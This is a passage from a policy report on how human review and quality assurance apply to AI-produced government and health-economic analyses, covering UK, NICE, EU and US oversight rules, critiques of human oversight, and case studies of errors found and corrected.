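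The book's assumptions log would help an assurer. For each assumption, it should give the reason, the effect on the result, who made it and who signed it off. Language models often fill gaps without being asked, so an accurate log would list the model as the source of some assumptions. A person then has to adopt or remove each of these.

### Matching the effort to the risk

All government analysis needs some assurance, but the amount depends on the risk. The Government Analysis Function defines risk as the combination of how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. The harm depends on the decision and the analyst can rarely reduce it, so extra checking mainly makes an error less likely.

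A workbook for a staff seminar needs little checking. The same workbook needs far more if a department will use it to decide whether to spend £18 million on 1,000 patients, especially if it is the only basis for the decision. A new method also needs more checking than a familiar one. If the risk is still high after these checks, the department should consider abandoning the analysis. If it goes ahead anyway, the commissioner should fully understand the risk.

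The book's advice on repeated analyses works badly when AI produces the analysis. It tells the assurer to concentrate on version control and on the data and settings for each run, which makes sense if the code stays the same. But a language model may write different code each time, as it did in the eye-disease study by Wu and colleagues. The department therefore has to keep the code that the assurer checked or have the new code assured from the beginning.

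### The assurance statement and sign-off

An assurance statement briefly describes which checks people carried out and the known limits of the analysis. For the treatment, a useful statement might read as follows:

*An economist outside the project traced the cost, the added survival and the quality weight to their sources. Nobody traced the other inputs. The result reaches £25,000 per QALY if the quality weight falls from 0.75 to 0.72.*

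Someone must have opened the survey to write the first sentence truthfully, but not to write that the workbook "has passed quality assurance."

The approver must review the evidence of checking and be confident that the analysis is good enough. The approver is also advised, but not required, to challenge the analyst. The approver should record the approval, for example in the minutes of a board meeting. For an AI-produced analysis, the record should identify the exact version of the workbook, because a later run may give a different answer.

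A contractor may act as analyst, assurer and approver, but the department that commissioned the work remains accountable for meeting the book's requirements. Departments should also publish a list of their business-critical models at least once a year. Each entry needs only the name, the purpose and links to any published material, so a reader could not tell from it whether an AI system wrote the model's code.

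### What the AQuA Book says about AI

The book treats most AI as a "black box", a system whose workings people cannot see or easily understand. Before choosing one, the commissioner and the analyst should discuss whether it suits the problem and whether the organisation has the skills to use it. The analyst should then plan how to test it, ideally on data not used to build it. Subject experts should examine the output. At sign-off, the approver is responsible for confirming that the risks and ethical questions have been addressed. Reviews should continue afterwards, because a system built on old data can become less accurate as conditions change.

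This advice is better suited to an AI system that forecasts from hospital data than to a language model that writes a workbook. Although nobody can see why the language model typed 0.75, a reviewer can compare the cell with the survey. A reviewer who tested only the workbook's outputs, as if it were a black box, would miss the error.

The timing of the revision may explain the gap. In the Government Actuary's Department's *How we wrote the AQuA Book* (2025), a contributor says that large language models had improved significantly since the project began.

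### NICE's position on AI in submitted evidence

Companies that want the health service to pay for a drug submit their own analyses to NICE. NICE's *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting* tells them to use AI only where it has demonstrable value. They should declare its use, explain why they chose the method and report what people contributed. AI should add to human work, not replace it, and a "capable and informed" person should be involved. The company remains accountable for everything it submits.

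NICE asks for particular care when AI helps estimate how much better one treatment is than another, because such an estimate can strongly influence the decision. Companies should vary the assumptions and compare the result with those of other suitable methods and with the clinical evidence.

The statement does not require the capable and informed person to be independent of the team that built the analysis, so a company could name the economist who wrote the prompts. NICE's committees still have some protection, because outside academic groups examine company submissions.

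### The October 2025 principles

NICE's HTA Lab, which explores new methods for assessing health technologies, has published a more detailed set of 19 principles for generative AI in economic models, *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) best practice principles* (2025). Under these principles, people with the relevant expertise should oversee each critical stage. For instance, a clinician might check survival assumptions and a data scientist might check data preparation. A diagram should also show which tasks people did and which the AI system did.

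Companies should also log their prompts and the version of the language model that produced each output. The log should include data sources they considered and later dropped. That would help a reviewer see whether someone had searched for a convenient result, but only if the log is complete.

Another suggestion is that companies new to AI consider submitting a conventional quantitative model alongside the AI-assisted one. This lets reviewers compare the two, but it loses much of the time that AI saves, and the comparison can miss a wrong input that both models use.

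The HTA Lab based the principles partly on tests with outside companies. In one, Estima Scientific's AI tool rebuilt a NICE model on medicines that can cause dependence or withdrawal symptoms. A person checked the 1,500 lines of code and found three errors. Yet total costs and QALYs differed from the original by 23% with one language model and 37% with another. The conclusion about cost-effectiveness stayed the same. Estima attributed most of the difference to different assumptions and modelling approaches. NICE therefore recommends checking the code line by line and getting an economist's input wherever the AI system makes an important assumption.

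In another test, an AI tool ran NICE's 14-item checklist on an asthma model. The tool and a human reviewer both passed the model on 12 items, and one item did not apply. The tool failed the model on the remaining item, which sets all quality weights to zero, because a person had forgotten to reset the weights for age and sex. Once someone corrected the set-up, the model passed. A reviewer of an automated check therefore has to check its set-up as well as its result.

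The principles are advisory, so a company that ignores them breaks no rule, although a committee could still doubt its results. The HTA Lab's report will not count as relevant to any future NICE decision.

### Updates in 2026

NICE said in October 2025 that it would add the principles to its position statement. In February 2026, *Guidance and plans for AI at NICE* (Sonabend-Friend, 2026) still listed the position statement and a 2024 statement of intent as the current guidance. In August 2026, NICE still gave 15 August 2024 as the date of the position statement's last review.

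NICE's *Unlocking Growth by Enabling Safe AI Innovation*, its plan for 2026/27, promises a fuller replacement by March 2027, in the form of a best-practice framework for using AI to produce and review evidence. The need for it has grown. In October 2025, NICE had not knowingly received an economic model that a company had built with generative AI. The plan says NICE believes industry is already using AI for several parts of this work.

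NICE also wants to use AI itself and, by 2030, to halve the staff time that each piece of guidance takes. Faster literature searches could leave more time for checking inputs, but cutting the time spent on checks would weaken one of the conditions of meaningful review. Sonabend-Friend's slides on the future of health technology assessment include AI agents "trusted to perform without human intervention". Such agents are a research idea, not current policy, but they would be hard to reconcile with the principle that AI should not replace people.

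### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, an EU law, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system.

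Awareness of automation bias does not ensure that reviewers catch errors. The business users in Virk and Liu's study had clear warnings about AI mistakes and still missed serious flaws. Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains that Article 26 of the Act also requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it.

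Article 14 requires a check by a second person only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The British guidance in the AQuA Book is stricter than the European law on this point, because it requires an independent second person to check every government analysis.

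### Why most policy analyses fall outside the Act

Most uses of AI are not high-risk under the Act. The high-risk rules cover only AI in certain regulated products and the uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe that list as exhaustive. It includes systems that public authorities use to judge whether a person qualifies for essential services. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* notes that these services include healthcare.

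A cost-effectiveness analysis for a whole group of patients does not assess any individual. In a similar example from the draft guidelines, a system that analyses schooling trends for policymakers falls outside the education rule because nobody uses its output to make decisions about individual students. By the same reasoning, the treatment workbook would fall outside Article 14 even if the decision based on it affected thousands of patients.

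If the department then uses an AI system to decide which patients qualify for the treatment, however, that system would probably be high-risk. The European Commission also treats linked AI systems as one if their combined output materially influences a decision about an individual. An AI-produced analysis that fed a cut-off score directly into the eligibility system might therefore come under the Act as well.

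A system's classification depends on its purpose, so adding a human reviewer does not take it off the high-risk list. The European Commission's *Article 6* page describes an exemption for some limited tasks, such as preparing material for an assessment, but the exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The EU postponed the rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of them, on quality management.

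Effective oversight is also hard to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests do not easily address it. For example, an inspector can confirm that a stop button works without learning whether the person in charge would recognise a reason to press it.

### Rules in the United States

The HTA Lab cites the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for its principle that oversight should match the risk. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Under the draft, a company states the question, defines the AI system's role in answering it and assesses the risk. It then plans how to show that the output is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the output is good enough for that use.

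The risk depends on how much the AI output influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. If an AI-produced analysis is the only evidence that a dose is safe, both are high. Adding results from a clinical trial reduces the influence of the AI output, but a wrong decision would be just as serious.

Even final FDA guidance generally makes recommendations that do not bind companies. The FDA does not consider whether a drug is worth its price, so a cost-effectiveness analysis falls outside this framework.

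Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, governs federal agencies' own use of AI. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices for such systems, including testing before use, staff training and human oversight. They must stop using a system that does not comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

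Under this definition, a policy analysis could be high-impact if an agency relied on it heavily for a decision that affects safety. If it were one of several sources of advice, it would probably fall outside the rule. An agency therefore has some room to avoid the requirements by describing a decisive analysis as background.

The table compares the rules on the same points.

| Rules | Who reviews | Power to stop | Analysis that only informs a policy |
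|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA Book | A skilled person independent of the analyst | The approver can refuse sign-off | Covered |
| NICE's statement and principles | A capable person with relevant expertise | Not specified | Covered if a company submits it |
| EU AI Act | A trained person with authority | Reviewer can override the output or stop the system | Probably outside |
| FDA draft guidance | Left largely to the company | Not specified | Covered only as evidence on a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality |
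| US memorandum M-25-21 | Trained agency staff | Agency must stop using a non-compliant system | Covered only if a principal basis for a high-impact decision |

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

All these rules assume that a suitable person can find the errors. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, challenged that assumption in 2021 after examining 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Green argued that people are mostly unable to do what such policies require, because they accept wrong advice and override good advice. An oversight rule can make matters worse by making a flawed tool look safe. When the tool fails, the agency that chose it can blame the official who was supposed to catch the mistake.

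A practitioner quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly warns that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea".

Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and present evidence that its planned oversight works. Under this proposal, the public would then have a chance to examine the justification and evidence.

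A health department could produce such evidence by planting errors in old workbooks and counting how many its reviewers find. The UK's energy department already uses a deliberately sabotaged model in its quality assurance training, according to the Government Analysis Function. If reviewers found 12 of 20 planted errors, the detection rate would be 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. With 100 planted errors and the same detection rate, the range would narrow to about 50% to 70%.

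The department would still have to decide what detection rate is good enough. People also find only about 60% of errors in ordinary spreadsheets, so rejecting AI-produced analysis at that rate would hold it to a higher standard than the work it replaces. The HTA Lab's principles sensibly recommend comparing AI with typical human error rates as well as with an ideal. But the number of errors also matters, because if AI-produced workbooks contain twice as many, the same detection rate leaves twice as many undetected.

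Much of Green's evidence also concerns tools that advise on individual cases, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. An official who handles many cases a day has far less time for each one than an assurer has for a policy analysis. More time makes good oversight more likely but does not guarantee it, as the experiments with planted errors show.

### Who answers for a mistake

A common reply to Green is that removing human review would leave nobody answerable, because ministers and parliamentary committees cannot hold a language model responsible for a wrong figure. A minister can question the person who approved it, and a committee can call a senior official to give evidence.

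This is a good reason to keep a named person on every analysis, but it does not refute Green. Under Green's proposal, an agency that cannot show that people can oversee a tool would have to stop using it rather than run it unsupervised. A signature establishes only who is responsible for an analysis, and a person can be fully responsible for a figure they had no realistic chance of checking.

Organisations can avoid making the reviewer a scapegoat by separating these responsibilities. The department is responsible for choosing the AI system and for giving people enough time and access. The assurer is responsible for the checks listed in the assurance statement, and the approver for deciding that those checks were enough. If the assurer reports in the statement that nobody traced the quality weight and the approver signs anyway, the approver, not the assurer, has to explain the decision to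 sign.

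## How review has changed decisions and their results

A reviewer who finds an error has not yet changed a decision. In the worked example, four things would have to happen in turn:

- The reviewer opens the survey and sees that the quality weight is 0.50 (an error found).
- The analyst corrects the workbook, and the cost per QALY rises from £24,000 to £36,000 (an analysis corrected).
- The department decides not to pay for the treatment (a decision changed).
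- The £18 million goes to other care, which provides 720 QALYs instead of 500 (people better off).

Studies of review mostly measure the first two outcomes. A few reach the third, and hardly any evidence exists on the fourth.

### The West Coast rail franchise

One of the best-documented cases predates language models. In August 2012, the UK's Department for Transport announced that it would award First Group the contract to run trains between London and Glasgow. Seven weeks later, it cancelled the competition because officials had made errors in assessing the bids.

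A company that runs a rail franchise usually has little money of its own, so it may become insolvent if revenue falls short. To limit this risk, the department could require a bidder's parent company to commit to a loan. Officials planned to run each bid through 500 economic scenarios and to increase the loan until the operator became insolvent in no more than 22 of them (4.4%).

Sam Laidlaw, a non-executive member of the Department for Transport's board, led an inquiry into what went wrong. The department's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012) describes two main errors in the calculation. In one, officials read the model's results as cash amounts when they were in 2010 prices, which understated the loans by nearly 50%. At 3% inflation, £100 million in 2010 prices becomes about £147 million after 13 years, and the contract was to last longer than that.

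The other error concerned how strongly revenue responds to the economy. In the quantitative model, a 1% fall in GDP cut revenue by about 1.4%, while the guidance for bidders used 1.8% in another part of the same assessment. With 1.8% throughout, some loans would have had to be two to three times as large. At the amounts the department requested, the operator might have become insolvent in 150 scenarios (about 30%) instead of 22.

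Correct arithmetic would not have been enough, because the committee that set the loans departed from the published method and used its own judgement. It asked First for £190 million and Virgin, the other remaining bidder, for £40 million. The briefing paper for the minister still stated that the loan kept the risk of insolvency at 4.4%. The last of the nine checks, comparing that statement with what the committee had done, would have shown that the statement was untrue.

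The engineering firm Atkins raised concerns about the loans and the testing of bids at least three times, and the law firm Eversheds questioned the committee's approach within days, but neither could stop the award. The Department for Transport's inquiry found no evidence that ministers or the department's executive committee knew of the flaws before the announcement.

According to the National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012), officials had built the model for internal discussions about a different part of the contract and did no extra checks when they began to use it for the loans. They found the errors only while preparing to defend the award against a legal challenge by Virgin. Finding the errors therefore depended on a losing bidder with money for lawyers, and few policy analyses face such an opponent.

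By December 2012 the failed competition, the legal defence and the reviews that followed had cost £8.9 million, and three other franchise competitions were on hold. The Public Accounts Committee put the cost to taxpayers at £50 million or more, most of it compensation for bidders (*MPs publish report on the West Coast franchise competition*, 2013). The department had spent £1.9 million running the competition and had saved money by not hiring outside financial advisers.

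In this case people found the errors and the decision changed. It is less clear whether the public ended up better off. Cancelling the award avoided a contract with a high risk of failure, but it was expensive. The inquiry took no view on whether a different bidder would have won if the department had set the loans correctly.

### The Macpherson review

After the cancellation, the government asked Nick Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, to examine how departments check their quantitative models. HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013) made eight recommendations. One was that each important model should have one senior owner throughout its life. Another was that papers relying on a model's results should summarise the checks, including how much outside experts challenged the work. The AQuA Book grew out of this review.

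Macpherson's team also looked at working culture. Many interviewees wanted analysts to be able to refuse requests when there was too little time or data to produce a sound result. One department held regular meetings where each modeller presented an error and explained what had gone wrong.

The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) describes departments' progress nine years later. Their registers listed 962 business-critical models, but only nine of 17 departments had published a register. The auditors sampled 75 models and found no public information on 45 of them. Departments also used six different definitions of "business-critical". These figures measure whether departments adopted the procedures, but not whether the reforms reduced errors.

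### Corrections to company models at NICE

NICE provides better data because the outside academic group that examines a company's submission can recalculate the result. *The type and impact of Evidence Review Group (ERG) exploratory analyses* (Carroll, Kaltenthaler and Hill-McManus, 2017) covers 100 appraisals from 2009 to 2014. In 93 of them, the outside group produced at least one new cost-per-QALY estimate, with a median of seven. In about 35% of reports, the group corrected a clear error in the company's model, and in 89% it tested a choice on which experts could reasonably disagree.

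The clear errors that Carroll and colleagues quote were often trivial. In the submission on pemetrexed, a cancer drug, the outside group found an arithmetic error, and correcting it raised the cost per QALY by £85, from £33,732 to £33,817. All the group's changes together raised it to £47,239, so a reviewer who corrected only the arithmetic would have missed almost all of the increase.

Carroll and colleagues then checked whether NICE's committees cited the outside groups' figures as a reason for their recommendations. The figures clearly influenced 72% of draft recommendations (55 of 76) and 47% of final ones (44 of 93). The share fell partly because companies respond to an unfavourable draft with new analyses or a lower price, so the original corrections are out of date by the final decision.

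Committees often rejected the company's figure without accepting another. NICE issued a draft in 81 of the appraisals, and in 33 of those the company had claimed a cost below £20,000 per QALY, then the lower end of NICE's range. Only nine of the 33 still had a figure below £20,000 in the draft. The committee preferred a higher figure in four and found no figure it could accept in the other 20. These counts overstate how often company figures are rejected, because NICE skips the draft when it is satisfied with the submission, as it was in the other 19 appraisals.

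Further analysis can also lower an estimate that review had raised. For rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents strokes, the company claimed a cost of £18,883 per QALY. The outside group's estimates went up to £62,568, and the committee at first accepted that the true figure could be that high. After further analyses, the committee settled on a range of £2,870 to £29,500 and judged the drug good value.

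Price discounts are the nearest thing to evidence that patients benefited. In 23 appraisals the company offered a discount after the draft, and in 15 of those the recommendation became more favourable. If the corrections prompted the discounts, the health service got the same drugs for less and could spend the difference on other patients. The study doesn't establish that the corrections prompted the discounts, because the companies might have planned them anyway.

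Errors remain common even after companies have checked their own economic models. Radeva, Hopkin and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of technical errors and validation processes in economic models*, counted the errors reported in all 41 appraisals of single drugs that NICE completed in 2017. All the models had been validated in some way, but only two appraisals had no reported errors and 20 had at least five. Wrongly copied values made up 29% of the errors, and faulty logic another 29%.

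In eight of the 41 appraisals, an error was notable enough to appear in NICE's final document, and NICE recommended the drug in all eight. The corrected figures may still have been acceptable, or the companies may have lowered their prices. Eight cases are too few to conclude that errors never lead to a refusal. If 30% of such errors did, NICE would still recommend all eight drugs about 6% of the time.

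Independent reviewers in Canada made larger changes. *Comparing Manufacturer Submitted and Pan-Canadian Oncology Drug Review Reanalysed Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratios* covers 73 uses of cancer drugs. The companies' cost-effectiveness ratios averaged $134,241 per QALY, while the reviewers' low and high estimates averaged $166,382 and $365,018. Only 26% of the companies' ratios fell within the reviewers' range.

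Much of this gap probably reflects judgement about the future rather than mistakes in formulas. Trials of cancer drugs usually end while many patients are still alive, so someone has to estimate how much longer those patients will live. According to *Appraisals by Health Technology Assessment Agencies of Economic Evaluations*, NICE criticised the company's estimate of overall survival in 61% of the cancer submissions it covered. Companies have a financial reason to choose favourable assumptions, but a reviewer's more cautious assumption isn't necessarily right.

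Outside reviewers seem to have gained influence at NICE since then. The ABPI, the drug industry's trade body, reports that the figure NICE used for its decision was closer to the outside group's estimate in 55% of topics in 2023–24 and in 70% in 2024–25. These percentages don't show whether the figures NICE used were correct.

Assessors also make errors. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Minimizing the Risk of Mistakes in HTA* gives an example from the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a US organisation that judges whether drugs are worth their price. In December 2020 it put the cost-effective price of a bladder cancer drug at $121,000 to $201,000. After spotting a data-entry error, it raised the range by about 30%, to between $158,600 and $262,000. An insurer that had relied on the first range would have bargained for too low a price.

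Some corrections come long after an analysis is in use. *Errors in Simulation Model* (2024) corrected a study of the cost-effectiveness of Alzheimer's drugs nearly three years after its publication in October 2021. A minus sign in the study had become a plus, and correcting it changed some of the costs and ratios. An official who used the study before then would have had no warning of the error.

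### Official documents with invented sources

Public cases involving AI are mostly about problems with references. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) counts five times that AI-generated text or citations embarrassed governments. The best known involves a report that Deloitte produced for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations for about A$440,000. The report assessed the rules and software that penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. The table compares it with Deloitte's health workforce report for Newfoundland and Labrador and a White House report on children's health, all from 2025.

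| Report | What was wrong | Who found it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, Australia | Works that do not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment | An academic at the University of Sydney | Deloitte corrected the report and repaid part of its fee. The recommendations stayed the same |
| Deloitte, Newfoundland and Labrador | Made-up papers in support of cost-effectiveness analyses | A local news outlet, *The Independent* | Deloitte undertook to correct the citations and stood by its findings |
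| White House, children's health | Seven studies that do not exist | The US news site NOTUS | The White House replaced the references and kept the substance |

Deloitte disclosed in the corrected Australian report that it had used GPT-4o. The White House blamed formatting and did not confirm using AI, although some of the links contained a marker that ChatGPT adds to its sources.

In all three cases, outsiders found the errors after publication, and no government is known to have changed a decision as a result. The conclusions may never have depended on the invented sources, or nobody may have reconsidered those conclusions. To find out, a reviewer would have to list the claims that each invented source supported and look for real evidence for them. In the Canadian report, for example, a cost-effectiveness claim that rested on a made-up paper is unsupported unless someone finds real evidence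 for it.

These cases are probably a poor guide to which AI errors are most common or most harmful, because anyone with a PDF and a search engine can discover that a cited paper does not exist, while a mistyped quality weight in an unpublished workbook would not be reported in the news. The Wellington staffing review is a rarer case in which a published number changed, though AI may not have caused its errors.

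### The Home Office's asylum summaries

The UK Home Office uses GPT-4o to summarise asylum interviews, a task that produces text rather than calculations. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that Home Office experts checked a small sample of 203 summaries between April and July 2026, after every caseworker had received the tool. About 45 of them, or 22%, failed. In an earlier pilot, 9% failed, and the Home Office removed those summaries from the trial.

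If the experts chose the 203 at random, the true failure rate was probably between 17% and 28%. A second stage of checks makes this estimate less certain, because 30 of its 56 summaries failed and the Home Office has not made clear what counts as a failure. If only those 30 were unfit for use, the rate would be 15%, with a range of about 11% to 20%.

A random sample of 203 summaries gives about as precise an estimate of the failure rate for 70,000 cases, the estimated number in those months, as it would for 7,000. The percentage checked therefore hardly matters for this estimate, though *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* objects that the experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries. Its publisher, Open Rights Group, campaigns against AI in immigration decisions.

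Reviewing a sample can show a department that it has a problem, but someone still has to check the cases outside the sample to correct the errors there. With one summary per case and a failure rate of 22%, about 15,400 summaries would have been faulty, and the experts found 45 of them. The other errors stayed in the files unless caseworkers compared the remaining summaries with the interview transcripts.

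The Home Office plans no independent audit and has refused to release its prompts or explain how it tests the tools. The minister responsible, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that testing had stopped on a second AI tool, which caseworkers use to search for information about applicants' home countries. Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools.

The sampling measured only errors found, so it does not show whether a faulty summary led to a wrong asylum decision. The promised gains in speed are also hard to see. According to the campaign group's analysis, monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than a year earlier, and the average wait between interview and decision was 29% longer. These figures don't prove that the tools slowed decisions, because staffing and the mix of cases also affect them.

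### Whether people and AI do better together

The right answer to a real decision is rarely known, so researchers often use experiments to test whether a person and an AI system together are more accurate than either alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 such experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two was better alone.

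Whether people and AI did better together than either did alone depended on which was better at the task. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. People who are good at a task may also be better at telling when to follow the AI. Combinations also tended to lose accuracy on decision tasks and did better on creative ones. Review is closer to a decision task.

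The AI systems in those experiments are now old, and later results fit the pattern only partly. In the diagnosis trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone scored slightly higher than the clinicians who worked with it, as the meta-analysis would predict. But in the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, human-only teams were better than AI-led teams at finding major errors, so the meta-analysis would predict that combining people with ChatGPT would improve their performance, and it made it worse.

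An average over many tasks is therefore a weak guide for a department setting up a review. If the department tests its own reviewers with planted errors, it should test them both with and without the AI system.

### What a review is worth

The value of a review is the loss it prevents by correcting errors, minus the reviewers' time and the losses it causes by delaying the decision or changing a correct result.

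The rail franchise allows a simple estimate. Suppose an outside audit would have cost £200,000 and had a 60% chance of preventing the £50 million loss. It would have been worth buying if the chance of such a failure was above:

£200,000 ÷ (0.6 × £50 million) ≈ 0.7%

The 60% is a high estimate, because an audit of the quantitative model would not have stopped the committee from departing from the published method. With a 20% chance of preventing the loss, the audit would pay for itself if the chance of failure was above 2%.

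For a health department, the estimate also has to include delay and mistaken corrections. Suppose that a department receives 100 workbooks in a year, each for a treatment that 1,000 patients would receive. Apart from the loss in the first item, which comes from the worked example, all the figures are invented:

- Ten workbooks contain an error that would make the department fund a poor treatment. Each such decision loses 220 QALYs, worth £5.5 million at £25,000 per QALY.
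- Another 45 are for good treatments, each worth £2.5 million a year more than it costs. The department would rightly refuse the remaining 45.
- Reviewers find six of the ten errors, and the department acts on five of them.
- Each review costs £10,000 and delays the decision by two weeks.
- One reviewer mistakenly persuades the department to refuse a good treatment.

| Effect of 100 reviews | Value |
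|---|---|
| Five poor treatments refused | +£27.5 million |
| Reviewers' time | −£1.0 million |
| Two-week delay to 44 good treatments | −£4.2 million |
| One good treatment wrongly refused | −£2.5 million |
| **Total** | **+£19.8 million** |

Each review is worth about £198,000, nearly 20 times what the reviewer costs. The estimate covers only one year of patients, and a wrong approval or refusal does more harm the longer it stands.

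The result depends heavily on whether the department acts on the errors reviewers find. If it acts on only one of the six errors, the total falls to a loss of about £2.2 million, although the reviewers have done the same work. The loss is the same if only two of the 100 workbooks contain a material error and the department catches and corrects one of them. It therefore makes sense to review most thoroughly where errors are likely and the decision is still open.

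Delay can also cancel the benefit of review. If each review takes three months instead of two weeks, delaying the good treatments loses £27.5 million, as much as the review saves, and the result is a net loss of £3.5 million. Reviewers can avoid much of this delay by checking the inputs while the analyst is still building the workbook.

An AI checker that helped the department stop two more poor treatments would gain the department £11 million. But if its false alarms also led the department to refuse five more good treatments, it would lose about £12.5 million and be worse off than before. To replace these invented figures with real ones, a department would have to record whether each error its reviewers reported was real, whether the analyst corrected it and whether the decision changed.
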